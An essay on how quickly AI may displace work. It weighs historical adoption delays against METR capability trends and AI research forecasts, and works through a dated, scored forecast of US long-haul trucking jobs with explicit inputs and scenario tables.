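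The time that workers say AI saves them rose by about 0.6 per cent of work hours in a year and a half, or 0.4 per cent a year. If employers had used all of the extra time saved to cut jobs, the United States would have added about 50,000 fewer jobs a month. That is smaller than the margin of error in the official estimate of monthly job growth, which is more than 100,000. Averaging over several years reduces that error, but interest rates and immigration also affect hiring, and nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without AI.

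In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, an efficiency gain that spreads over seven years hardly reduces paid hours. If the same gain spreads over two years and firms are slow to expand, paid hours fall by 1.1 to 1.9 per cent. Esposito and Zhang think a fall of that size would have appeared as a stall in total payroll. Payroll has not stalled, which is evidence against a large and sudden effect, but it would look the same now whether the effect was slow or there was none.

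Payroll records also leave out people who work for themselves. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Many of those businesses are part-time, and nobody knows how many of their owners started working for themselves because AI made it easier and how many because they could not find a job.

If AI is displacing workers slowly, the effect should appear in exposed occupations, and in the hiring of beginners, before it appears in an industry's total employment. The gap Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found fits this pattern. Slow displacement will become the more likely explanation if the gap keeps widening as AI use deepens and older workers in the same jobs also begin to fall behind. If the gap closes when hiring recovers while AI use is still rising, the business cycle will look like the main cause.

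## Whether advanced AI should be expected to displace work slowly

Payroll data are not yet enough to tell whether AI is displacing work slowly or not at all, so people who expect slow displacement mostly argue from history. Farm hands and telephone operators kept their jobs for decades after machines could do much of their work, and these people expect the same for office workers.

The best-known version of the argument is by two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They divide AI's progress into the same stages Grübler uses, invention, innovation and diffusion, and expect each to move at its own pace. In safety-critical work, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do. In slides with the same title, Narayanan also points to a "big gap between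 models and products".

Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument in May 2026, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but is more worried about AI's dangers. They wrote that companies must build products, change how they work and deal with regulation before a new capability has much economic effect. They therefore think rapid, widespread job losses are unlikely, despite warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

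Written out as premises, the argument from history is:

1. Earlier technologies took decades to displace occupations after they worked.
2. The delay came from complementary investment, capital turnover, regulation and learning.
3. The same causes bind advanced AI.
4. Nothing about AI shortens them enough to matter.

This argument places no limit on how capable AI can become, so an impressive new model does not refute it. A critic has to show that one of its premises is false.

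The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to comparing AI with earlier technologies, because AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike them. But it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Critics of their wider outlook can therefore still accept much of what they say about jobs.

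### Past displacement was sometimes fast

The number of teamsters fell by half in the 1920s. When a city switched to dial telephones, it lost at least half of its young operators' jobs at once. Nationwide, operators' jobs disappeared slowly, largely because AT&T converted its exchanges one by one.

An AI company can release a new model to all its customers on the same day. Each firm still has to decide whether to give the model work that people do, but it does not have to wait for engineers to install equipment in its town. If most firms did so at about the same time and an occupation lost half its jobs in three years, attrition at 5 per cent a year would cover less than a third of the loss.

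Most of the nationwide cases were slow, but the fast ones show that speed depended on how many separate installations a technology needed. AI may need far fewer than the slow technologies did, so it could displace work faster.

### Much of the old delay was the machine still improving

Corn growers spent part of the delay in adoption waiting for a suitable tractor, telephone companies for better dial equipment, and factory owners for cheaper electricity. The delay is shorter if measured from when the machine could do the particular buyer's work at a reasonable price.

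This weakens the claim that investment, turnover, regulation and learning caused the delay. It also makes the speed of AI's improvement more important, and AI is improving very quickly on tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

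If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a 160-hour working month by about August 2027 and a 2,000-hour working year by the autumn of 2028. The pace is better established than the current horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

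It is unclear how well those tests predict performance in ordinary jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who read a chart of software tasks as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR has since added tasks that require more judgement, and the models do worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models are improving at this too, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest.

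Evidence also comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which measures how well coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, perform real tasks from the company's own researchers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

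The gap widens when the required success rate is higher. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal data with an extrapolation of METR's trend for the same models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also discusses objections, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible.

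How much unreliability matters depends on how easily someone can spot a mistake. Let p be the share of tasks that the AI does correctly and k the time needed to check a result, as a fraction of the time a person needs to do the task. If somebody checks every result and redoes the failures, the human time per task is k + (1 − p), so the saving is

1 − [k + (1 − p)] = p − k

If the AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time and checking its output takes a quarter as long as doing the work, it saves 55 per cent of the labour. At a 46 per cent success rate, it saves 21 per cent, and if checking then takes half as long as doing the work, using the AI takes longer than working without it. AI saves less labour on tasks that require a lot of judgement, because models fail at them more often and people take longer to notice the failures.

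By the strict definition, AI does not yet "work" for most whole jobs, because someone still has to stand by to check it. The small employment effects so far are what one would expect at this stage, and they are poor evidence of how long displacement will take once no one needs to check.

### AI needs less new equipment and perhaps less reorganisation

The need to replace old steam engines and horses slowed the spread of motors and tractors. Office workers can already use AI services on the computers they have, so replacing equipment hardly slows AI's spread in offices, though the data centres that run these services still take years to build. Learning to use AI is probably a smaller obstacle too, since nearly half of employed Americans already use generative AI at work.

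It is harder to judge whether the need to reorganise work will slow displacement. The argument from history is that firms will need years to redesign their work around AI, as factory owners did with electric motors, and that large job losses will come only afterwards.

But an AI able to do a whole remote job could receive the same messages, use the same software and report to the same manager as the person it replaced, whereas a motor could not take over a foreman's job as it stood. Employers routinely fill vacancies without redesigning the company. The more of a job a system can do, the less complementary investment it needs, so the old pattern of slow displacement may apply mainly to machines that do only part of a job.

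AI could also do some of the reorganising. Engineers had to plan electric factories, and toolmakers had to adapt their lathes. The equivalent work for AI includes connecting old databases, writing down procedures and testing new software, and coding agents are learning to do much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems to me weakest here, because it treats the time needed for integration as roughly fixed even though AI is getting better at doing that work.

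Some obstacles to displacement are not technical. Much of what an experienced employee knows is unwritten, such as which customer always pays late or which manager must approve a change before anyone else hears about it. New employees learn this from colleagues over months. An AI would need access to the same conversations, which many firms will hesitate to give. Once an AI has learned this, though, the firm can use copies of it throughout the company.

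Liability is a more durable obstacle. A firm that sends out a wrong invoice or a bad contract is responsible for it, even if an AI wrote it. An 80 per cent success rate may be acceptable for first drafts but ruinous for payments. Employers may therefore keep someone to check the work for serious errors well after the average result is good enough.

### New firms can skip the reorganisation

Like the newcomer in the electrification example, a firm that starts today has no old way of working to give up and no staff to dismiss. A new accounting firm could give most of its work to AI from the first day, and jobs would disappear at its older competitors even if they adopted nothing.

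Kapoor and Narayanan come close to granting the principle when they discuss misuse of AI. They worry more about misuse than about jobs, partly because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A new firm also avoids part of that process, but unlike an attacker it needs customers, insurance and sometimes a licence.

Winning customers can take a long time. If new firms with hardly any staff take 3 per cent of the older firms' remaining customers each year, the older firms still have about half their original customers after 23 years. At 10 per cent a year, they lose half in under seven years. The rate probably depends on how much cheaper the new firms are and how easily customers can switch, so translation agencies should lose many of their customers long before banks do.

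### The forecast of much faster change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to improve much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's picture suggests. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

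The main evidence Lifland and colleagues offer is a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck was yet visible. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.

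Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues' own methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a little later than most of those dates.

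The group's forecasting record is respectable, but its predictions have been a bit too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later data raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their companion essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology eerily accurate but are much less impressed by his predictions about its effects on society.

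*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) raises a different objection, that automating AI research is not enough to produce AI that is superhuman at everything. If AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, it might transform AI research while remaining mediocre at negotiating with suppliers. The assumption of no slowdown also looks weaker than it did in early November. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI has called for a slower pace, though without concrete commitments.

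Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to do the work. Even if they are right, employers could still take years to hand it over, as the argument from history predicts. But an AI better than top experts at virtually every task would also be better at integration, sales and legal compliance, so forecasters can't assume the delay would be as long as it was for earlier technologies.

How quickly AI displaces work depends on which obstacles remain. Suppose a technology takes 15 years to displace workers: six for firms to reorganise, five for old equipment to wear out, and four to satisfy regulators and train people. If AI needs no new office equipment and cuts reorganisation to two years, but regulation and training still take four, the total falls to six years. If the delays run at the same time instead of one after another, the total equals the longest delay, so it falls only from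 six years to four.

Limited computing capacity could become a new source of delay. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, nearly a hundred times the daily cost of a worker paid $60,000 a year. Those users are extreme, and other work costs far less. Google reported that a team of agents built an operating system for $917 while processing 2.6 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At that price, an agent that used 100 million tokens a day would cost about $35 a day.

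Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors doubt some of Google's account, partly because the "single prompt" behind the project was thousands of lines long. They still count the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. If millions of firms wanted such agents at once, the price would probably rise until new data centres opened, and AI would first displace the jobs it could do most cheaply.

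### Remote cognitive work

For work that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as bookkeeping or customer support by e-mail, the weakest premise in the argument for slow displacement is that the causes that slowed earlier technologies will also slow AI. There is little equipment to replace, usually no licence to obtain, and an AI able to do the whole job could fit into the existing organisation. The main obstacle to displacement is AI's unreliability, and its reliability could improve quickly.

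Once AI works without a person standing by, it could plausibly displace these jobs in a few years instead of a few decades. This is a judgement that the historical record can't settle, because no earlier machine has created this situation.

Evidence from a single occupation could help settle whether advanced AI will displace work slowly. Suppose AI begins to handle customer-support cases from start to finish, without a person checking each one. If firms halve the hours of work they buy for the same number of cases within about three years, and most of them have changed little else, reorganisation was not the obstacle. If people still handle most of the cases after five years, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about remote work. Comparing new firms with old ones would then help explain why. If new firms run with far fewer staff, that would suggest that reorganising is what holds old firms back.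 If staffing is similar in both, that would suggest the obstacle is liability or failures that tests had missed.

### Regulated professional work

In many places only a licensed person may sign a prescription, a structural drawing or a company's audit. These rules apply to AI, and they can last for decades. For this work, the weakest premise in the case for slow displacement is that nothing about AI shortens the delay enough to matter, because a rule about who signs may protect very little of the work that leads up to the signature.

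A rule that requires a driver in a truck takes up the driver's whole day, while a rule that requires a professional's signature may take up only minutes per case. If a professional spends 30 minutes on a case and AI reduces that to a five-minute review, the same caseload would need 83 per cent fewer of the profession's hours without any change in the law. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the saving is only a third. Assistants and trainees who prepare the cases have no comparable protection and may lose work first.

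Predictions about professions deserve some caution. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they could. Hospitals still employ radiologists, partly because of licensing but also because radiologists do more than read scans.

Licensed hours per case and the number of assistants per professional are useful measures of how much licensing rules protect jobs. If both fall sharply while the rules stay the same, the rules are protecting professional titles more than jobs. If insurers and courts insist on a full human review, hours per case will hardly fall, however good the AI becomes. A legislature could also remove the protection altogether by letting AI sign routine cases by itself.

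### Physical work

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is most likely to hold for work that involves moving or handling things, because manufacturers have to build the machines. If one general-purpose robot could replace two workers, replacing ten million workers would take five million robots, as many as the world's factories now have. At 600,000 a year, roughly the number of industrial robots installed in 2025, building them would take more than eight years. If output doubled every year from that level, building them would take a little over three years, but few manufacturers of heavy equipment have grown that fast for long.

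The weakest premise is the explanation for the past delay. In physical work, much of that delay was spent waiting for a machine that could do the job at all. Better AI could shorten that wait considerably without shortening the time needed to build and install the machines.

Wages could further slow the displacement of manual work. If AI pushed office workers into manual jobs, manual wages would tend to fall, and each robot would save its owner less money.

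The time a robot takes to start useful work at a new site would indicate how quickly robots will spread. If engineers still spend months setting up each one, robots will probably spread much as earlier equipment did. If robots can begin new tasks within days, the pace will depend on how many robots manufacturers can build, which can be tracked through their yearly output.

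## A dated forecast of displacement, worked through with numbers

To be scored, a forecast must give a place, a number and a date, and name the statistics that will settle it. "AI will replace truck drivers" gives none of these, so it can never be proved wrong. An example that can be scored is the forecast that in December 2036, long-distance truckload companies in the United States will employ at least 25 per cent fewer people than in December 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures after their annual revision. The revision matters because the bureau's first estimates can be far off. FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs* reports that there were far fewer trucking jobs in 2025 than the bureau initially estimated.

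A forecast like this depends on six estimates: when the machine will work, where the law will allow it, how fast owners will adopt it, how much of the work they will give it, how much demand will grow, and how many workers will leave anyway. A forecaster who writes them down separately can find out later which one was wrong. Exposure scores can't replace any of them. The bureau introduced AI exposure categories in August 2026, but TechInformed reports that the bureau says not to read them as forecasts of employment or worker replacement.

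### The inputs for long-haul truck drivers

Estimates of the number of long-haul drivers differ by a factor of two. Viscelli estimated 294,000, and Kristen Monaco, who studied trucking jobs with Maury Gittleman, told Fleet Owner there were 300,000 to 400,000. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (Waschik, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) treats 11,000 drivers as 1.7 per cent of the long-haul workforce, which implies about 650,000. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as long-haul. BusinessMirror's *Automation Isn’t About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (2019) defines it as 201 miles or more and finds that roughly a quarter of heavy trucks do such work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,235,100 heavy-truck driving jobs in 2024. This forecast uses a quarter of that, about 560,000.

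The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 4.4 per cent of heavy-truck drivers to leave the labour force each year and another 5.6 per cent to change occupation, a total of 10 per cent. The bureau doesn't count people who change jobs within an occupation, such as a long-haul driver who switches to local deliveries in a heavy truck, so the rate of departure from long-haul work is probably higher.

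If there is one truck for each driver, about 560,000 trucks do this work. Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, put the useful life of a long-haul tractor at about nine years, so owners buy about 62,000 a year.

A driverless truck can replace more than one driver because it doesn't need to rest. A person may drive at most 60 hours in seven days or 70 hours in eight, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. A truck that ran 18 hours a day would run 126 hours a week, about as much as two drivers. It would also wear out sooner. Tractors last roughly a million miles, so one that drove 200,000 miles a year would last five years.

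The most uncertain input is production. Aurora hoped to have hundreds of trucks by the end of 2026, so suppose manufacturers deliver 1,000 trucks in 2027 that routinely run without an observer. Deliveries then grow by 25 per cent a year in the slow path, 50 per cent in the middle path and 100 per cent in the fast path.

### When job losses overtake attrition

Let W be the amount of long-haul work, measured in full-time drivers, and N the number of driverless trucks in service. The number of jobs is then

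J = W − 2N

W starts at 560,000 and grows by 0.4 per cent a year, in line with the bureau's projection of 4 per cent more heavy-truck drivers between 2024 and 2034. Job losses first exceed attrition in the year when J falls by more than 10 per cent.

| Path | Driverless trucks at end of 2030 | Year losses first exceed attrition | Jobs lost that year | Drivers leaving that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
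| Fast | 15,000 | 2032 | 59,700 | 50,900 |
| Middle | 8,100 | 2036 | 64,400 | 44,700 |
| Slow | 5,800 | 2043 | 45,400 | 40,600 |

In the middle path, about 447,000 drivers are still working at the start of 2036. During the year the driverless fleet grows by 33,400 trucks, which replace 66,800 drivers, while growing demand adds back about 2,300 jobs. About 44,700 drivers leave anyway, so employers would have to dismiss about 20,000 more.

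By the crossing year in both the fast and middle paths, driverless trucks would be taking over nearly all the work of the trucks that wear out. Displacement could go faster only if owners sold trucks that still had years of use left, which they might well do if a driverless truck saved them $50,000 a year.

The next table changes one input of the middle path at a time.

| Change to the middle path | Year losses first exceed attrition |
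|---|---|
| Deliveries double every year | 2032 |
| 294,000 drivers instead of 560,000 | 2034 |
| Only people leaving the labour force count as attrition (4.4%) | 2034 |
| 650,000 drivers instead of 560,000 | 2036 |
| Each driverless truck replaces one driver and lasts nine years | 2037 |
| Long-haul work grows by 2% a year | 2037 |
| The first 1,000 trucks arrive in 2030 | 2039 |
| Deliveries grow by 25% a year | 2043 |

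The growth rate of production affects the forecast date far more than any other input does. Halving the number of drivers, which gets far more attention, brings the date forward by only two years, because a fleet growing by 50 per cent a year more than doubles in that time.

Permission from individual states matters less than one might expect. In the middle path, driverless trucks would be doing about 7 per cent of long-haul work at the end of 2032, and they could do all of that work outside California. A federal rule requiring drivers could still stop the whole process.

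Waschik and colleagues modelled the entire American economy and found a milder result. In their fast scenario, which they call intentionally very optimistic, driverless trucks make up 75 per cent of new purchases within ten years of becoming available. Even then, layoffs last only five years and never exceed 11,000 in a year. The slow and medium scenarios produce no layoffs. Taylor and Waschik, using the same model, assumed that the first firms would adopt the trucks in 2021 and found that layoffs would start in 2032. If adoption began in 2027 instead, layoffs would start in about 2038.

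How long trucks last explains much of this. If trucks last nine years and each driverless truck replaces one driver, making every new truck driverless would at first cut jobs by only about 11 per cent of the original number a year, barely faster than drivers leave. Dismissed drivers could also move to other trucking jobs, at least at first. About 168,000 of the other 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers leave each year, and Gittleman and Monaco expect short-haul work to be much harder to automate. But those jobs may pay less or be far from where the long-haul drivers live.

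### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to make a starting estimate. Those cases should resemble the new one in the factors that determined how quickly change happened. For driverless trucks, the best matches are expensive vehicles that owners replace as they wear out, such as tractors, diesel locomotives and the first motor trucks, rather than hybrid corn. For AI that does office work, personal computers and the internet are better guides than tractors to how fast people will start using it. They are poor guides to how fast employers will cut jobs, because neither could do a whole job alone.

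Forecasters may be tempted to pick the class after deciding on the answer. To guard against this, they can write down the class first, or try a second one and see how far the forecast moves.

New equipment usually takes 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level. The geometric mean of that range, about 21 years, serves as the starting estimate. A geometric mean suits durations because forecasters tend to be wrong by a factor of two, not by a fixed number of years. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for the details of the case. For long-haul trucks, suppose the driverless share of purchases rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent over ten years. If trucks last nine years, the driverless share of the fleet would take about 10.5 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

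Nobody has yet seen driverless trucks spread at scale, so the estimate from the reference class deserves more weight than the estimate specific to trucks, perhaps twice as much. Their weighted geometric average is a 10–90 time of about 17 years. On a logistic curve, that corresponds to early growth of about 30 per cent a year, close to the slow path. The middle path's growth of 50 per cent a year corresponds to a 10–90 time of 11 years, and doubling every year corresponds to just over six.

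Early growth can be a poor guide to how long adoption will take. The number of tractors on American farms grew by 73 per cent a year in the 1910s. A logistic curve fitted to that growth would have predicted a 10–90 time of eight years, but the actual time was about 34 years. The same figures show that production of a useful vehicle can grow faster than in the middle path for a decade, so the middle path isn't far-fetched.

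A reasonable judgement might give the slow path a 40 per cent chance, the middle path 25 per cent, the fast path 10 per cent, and something even slower, including failure, the remaining 25 per cent. The slower outcomes get most of the weight because companies have at least partly missed every target date for driverless vehicles that has come due. Long-haul jobs fall 32 per cent between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036 on the middle path, but only 5 per cent on the slow path. The forecast of a 25 per cent fall by December 2036 therefore gets a probability of 35 per cent, the combined chance of the middle and fast paths.

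A common way to score the forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the fall happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the forecaster would score 0.42 if the jobs go and 0.12 if they stay. A single score is weak evidence of skill, so it helps to make yearly forecasts of the number of driverless trucks as well.

The bureau's employment figures for truckload companies are an imperfect test of the forecast because they leave out self-employed drivers and drivers employed by shops, factories and builders. The figures also fall during freight recessions, so a 25 per cent fall would count as displacement only if driverless trucks had taken over a similar share of the work.

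### Office work and the speed of adoption

Office work has no equivalent of truck production, so a forecast has to start from the adoption curve. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, fixes the amount of work that AI will eventually take over and asks what difference speed makes. If ι (iota) is the share of all labour that firms eventually automate and *a* follows the logistic curve, then displacement per year, as a share of the workforce, is

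ικa(1 − a)

The annual displacement rate peaks at ικ/4, when adoption reaches 50 per cent. Levy Yeyati sets ι at 0.35 and starts with adoption at 10 per cent. With κ at 0.30, adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, and displacement peaks at about 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year. With κ at 1, the same rise takes 4.4 years and the peak is about 8.7 per cent. In both cases, total displacement from the starting point onward is 31.5 per cent of the workforce.

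Displaced workers in the model join a queue to retrain or otherwise find their way into new work. If U people are in the queue, the number who get through it per year is

Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where ρ is the rate at which people would get through if there were no crowding, and Z is the most that the system can handle. When the queue is short, people take about ten months on average. When it is long, the number getting through approaches Z however many are waiting, so each person waits longer. Some give up and leave the labour force, through disability benefits or early retirement for instance. Wages in the sectors that take in displaced workers also dip when many arrive at once, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

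In the slower transition, 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 per cent in the faster one. If capacity is half as large, the shares rise to 24 and 45 per cent.

The 8 per cent is an input to the model. Levy Yeyati chose the parameters to match a January 2024 government survey of displaced workers, which recorded who was out of the labour force at the time but not whether they stayed out. The estimate of how workers respond to longer waits comes from studies of unemployment insurance after the 2008 recession. Nobody has measured capacity, so the main scenario assumes it equals the peak of the slower transition. With American employment at 170 million, that is about 4.5 million people a year. The main federal training programme for dislocated workers trained 37,119 people in its 2024 programme year, though most people who lose a job find another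 without it.

The model also treats every lost job as a displaced worker. In practice, employers could make some of the cuts through attrition. At the peak of the faster transition, about 10 per cent of the remaining jobs disappear each year, roughly the rate at which truck drivers leave their occupation. But more than half of those drivers move to another occupation, which is much harder when AI is taking over a third of all work than when only one occupation is shrinking. If only people leaving the labour force count, at the truck drivers' rate of 4.4 per cent a year, attrition would cover the slower transition's peak losses of about 3 per cent of remaining jobs a year, but less than half of the faster transition's.

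The numbers are much smaller for a single group of occupations. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, or 4 per cent of about 18.8 million. That averages 75,000 a year. Applying Levy Yeyati's formula to that group alone gives peak losses of about 490,000 jobs a year in the slower transition and 1.6 million in the faster one. Even 1.6 million is about 1 per cent of all American workers, well within the capacity that Levy Yeyati assumes. The jump from 8 to 26 per cent therefore depends on AI displacing people across the whole economy at once, and does not apply to clerks alone.

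Levy Yeyati also calculates that the faster transition raises welfare only if full adoption makes labour at least 7.2 per cent more productive than it was at the start. If AI eventually automates 25 per cent of work instead of 35, the required gain falls to 3.8 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much work AI will automate, which the model takes as given.

Growing demand could save some of these jobs, but a forecast with a fixed ι leaves out that effect. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a small labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs at 70 per cent of the human wage. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, but hardly at all when it is 8. Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures are not estimates for any real economy. They do suggest that forecasters of office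 work should state their assumptions about demand as openly as their assumptions about AI.

### Signals that should change the forecast

New purchases are the best early signal for trucks, but the three paths look similar at first. At the end of 2028, there would be 3,000 driverless trucks in the fast path and about 2,250 in the slow one, a difference that one delayed factory could explain. By the end of 2030, there would be 15,000 in the fast path and 5,800 in the slow one.

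Suppose there are more than 10,000 trucks by then. A forecaster might put the chance of this at 80 per cent on the fast path, 30 per cent on the middle path, 5 per cent on the slow path and almost zero on anything slower. Multiplying each chance by that path's original weight and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent gives the fast path 46 per cent, the middle path 43 and the slow path 11. The probability of a 25 per cent fall in jobs by December 2036 would then rise from 35 to 89 per cent.

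The number of people entering the occupation is a less direct signal. If fewer people become drivers, the forecast should include fewer dismissals, but the date on which the trucks work shouldn't move earlier, since young people may only be anticipating them. In offices, a fall in hiring may itself be displacement. In Fofanah's simulation, when AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody, but unemployment still rises by 9.2 points because they fill openings with AI.

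Local cutovers can show effects that don't appear in a national average, as they did for telephone operators. If a carrier gives all its freight between two cities to driverless trucks, a researcher can count how many drivers each truck replaced and find out what those drivers did next. A researcher could do the same at a company that automates a whole queue of customer-support cases.

Total employment is slow to show displacement. Long-distance truckload employment in August 2026 was 10,000 jobs lower than a year earlier, though it had risen by 5,000 since January, according to Carrier Atlas' *Truck transportation adds 4,800 jobs in August BLS report* (2026). There were far too few driverless trucks to cause swings of that size. In the middle path, they would not replace 10,000 drivers in a single year until 2031, so until then their effect could be indistinguishable from an ordinary freight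 cycle.

### How well people and AI models forecast jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the most detailed forecasts, but they depend on stated assumptions, including that technology advances at its historical pace. The bureau says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. It also adjusts for new technologies only when the evidence is convincing. Its projections are therefore a sensible baseline for a world without fast displacement, but weak evidence that fast displacement won't happen.

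The bureau's projections for small, changing occupations can also shift a lot in a year. It projected that the number of wind turbine technicians would grow over ten years by 49.9 per cent in its 2025 edition and by 29.5 per cent in its 2026 edition. Both projections were for growth, and the bureau advises users to rely on direction and relative size more than on exact values.

Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, tested three language models on American job postings in 55 sectors. They gave the models figures for 2020 to 2023 and asked them to predict 2024 and 2025. On quarterly data, a simple average of the last three observations beat all three models, with less than half the mean squared error of the best one. On yearly data, the best model, GPT-4o-mini, had less than half the error of the simple average. All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker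 than today's, so the test is weak evidence of what current AI can do. The simple average is still an easy check for forecasters, because any method, human or machine, should at least beat it.

People have done well on short-term forecasts of things they partly control, such as American firms' own use of AI. Nobody has a comparable record for job losses ten years ahead, partly because few past forecasts named an occupation, a number and a date. Chace's prediction of fewer than 250,000 tractor-trailer drivers by 2030 included all three. Even on the fast path here, driverless trucks would have replaced only about 30,000 drivers by the end of that year.
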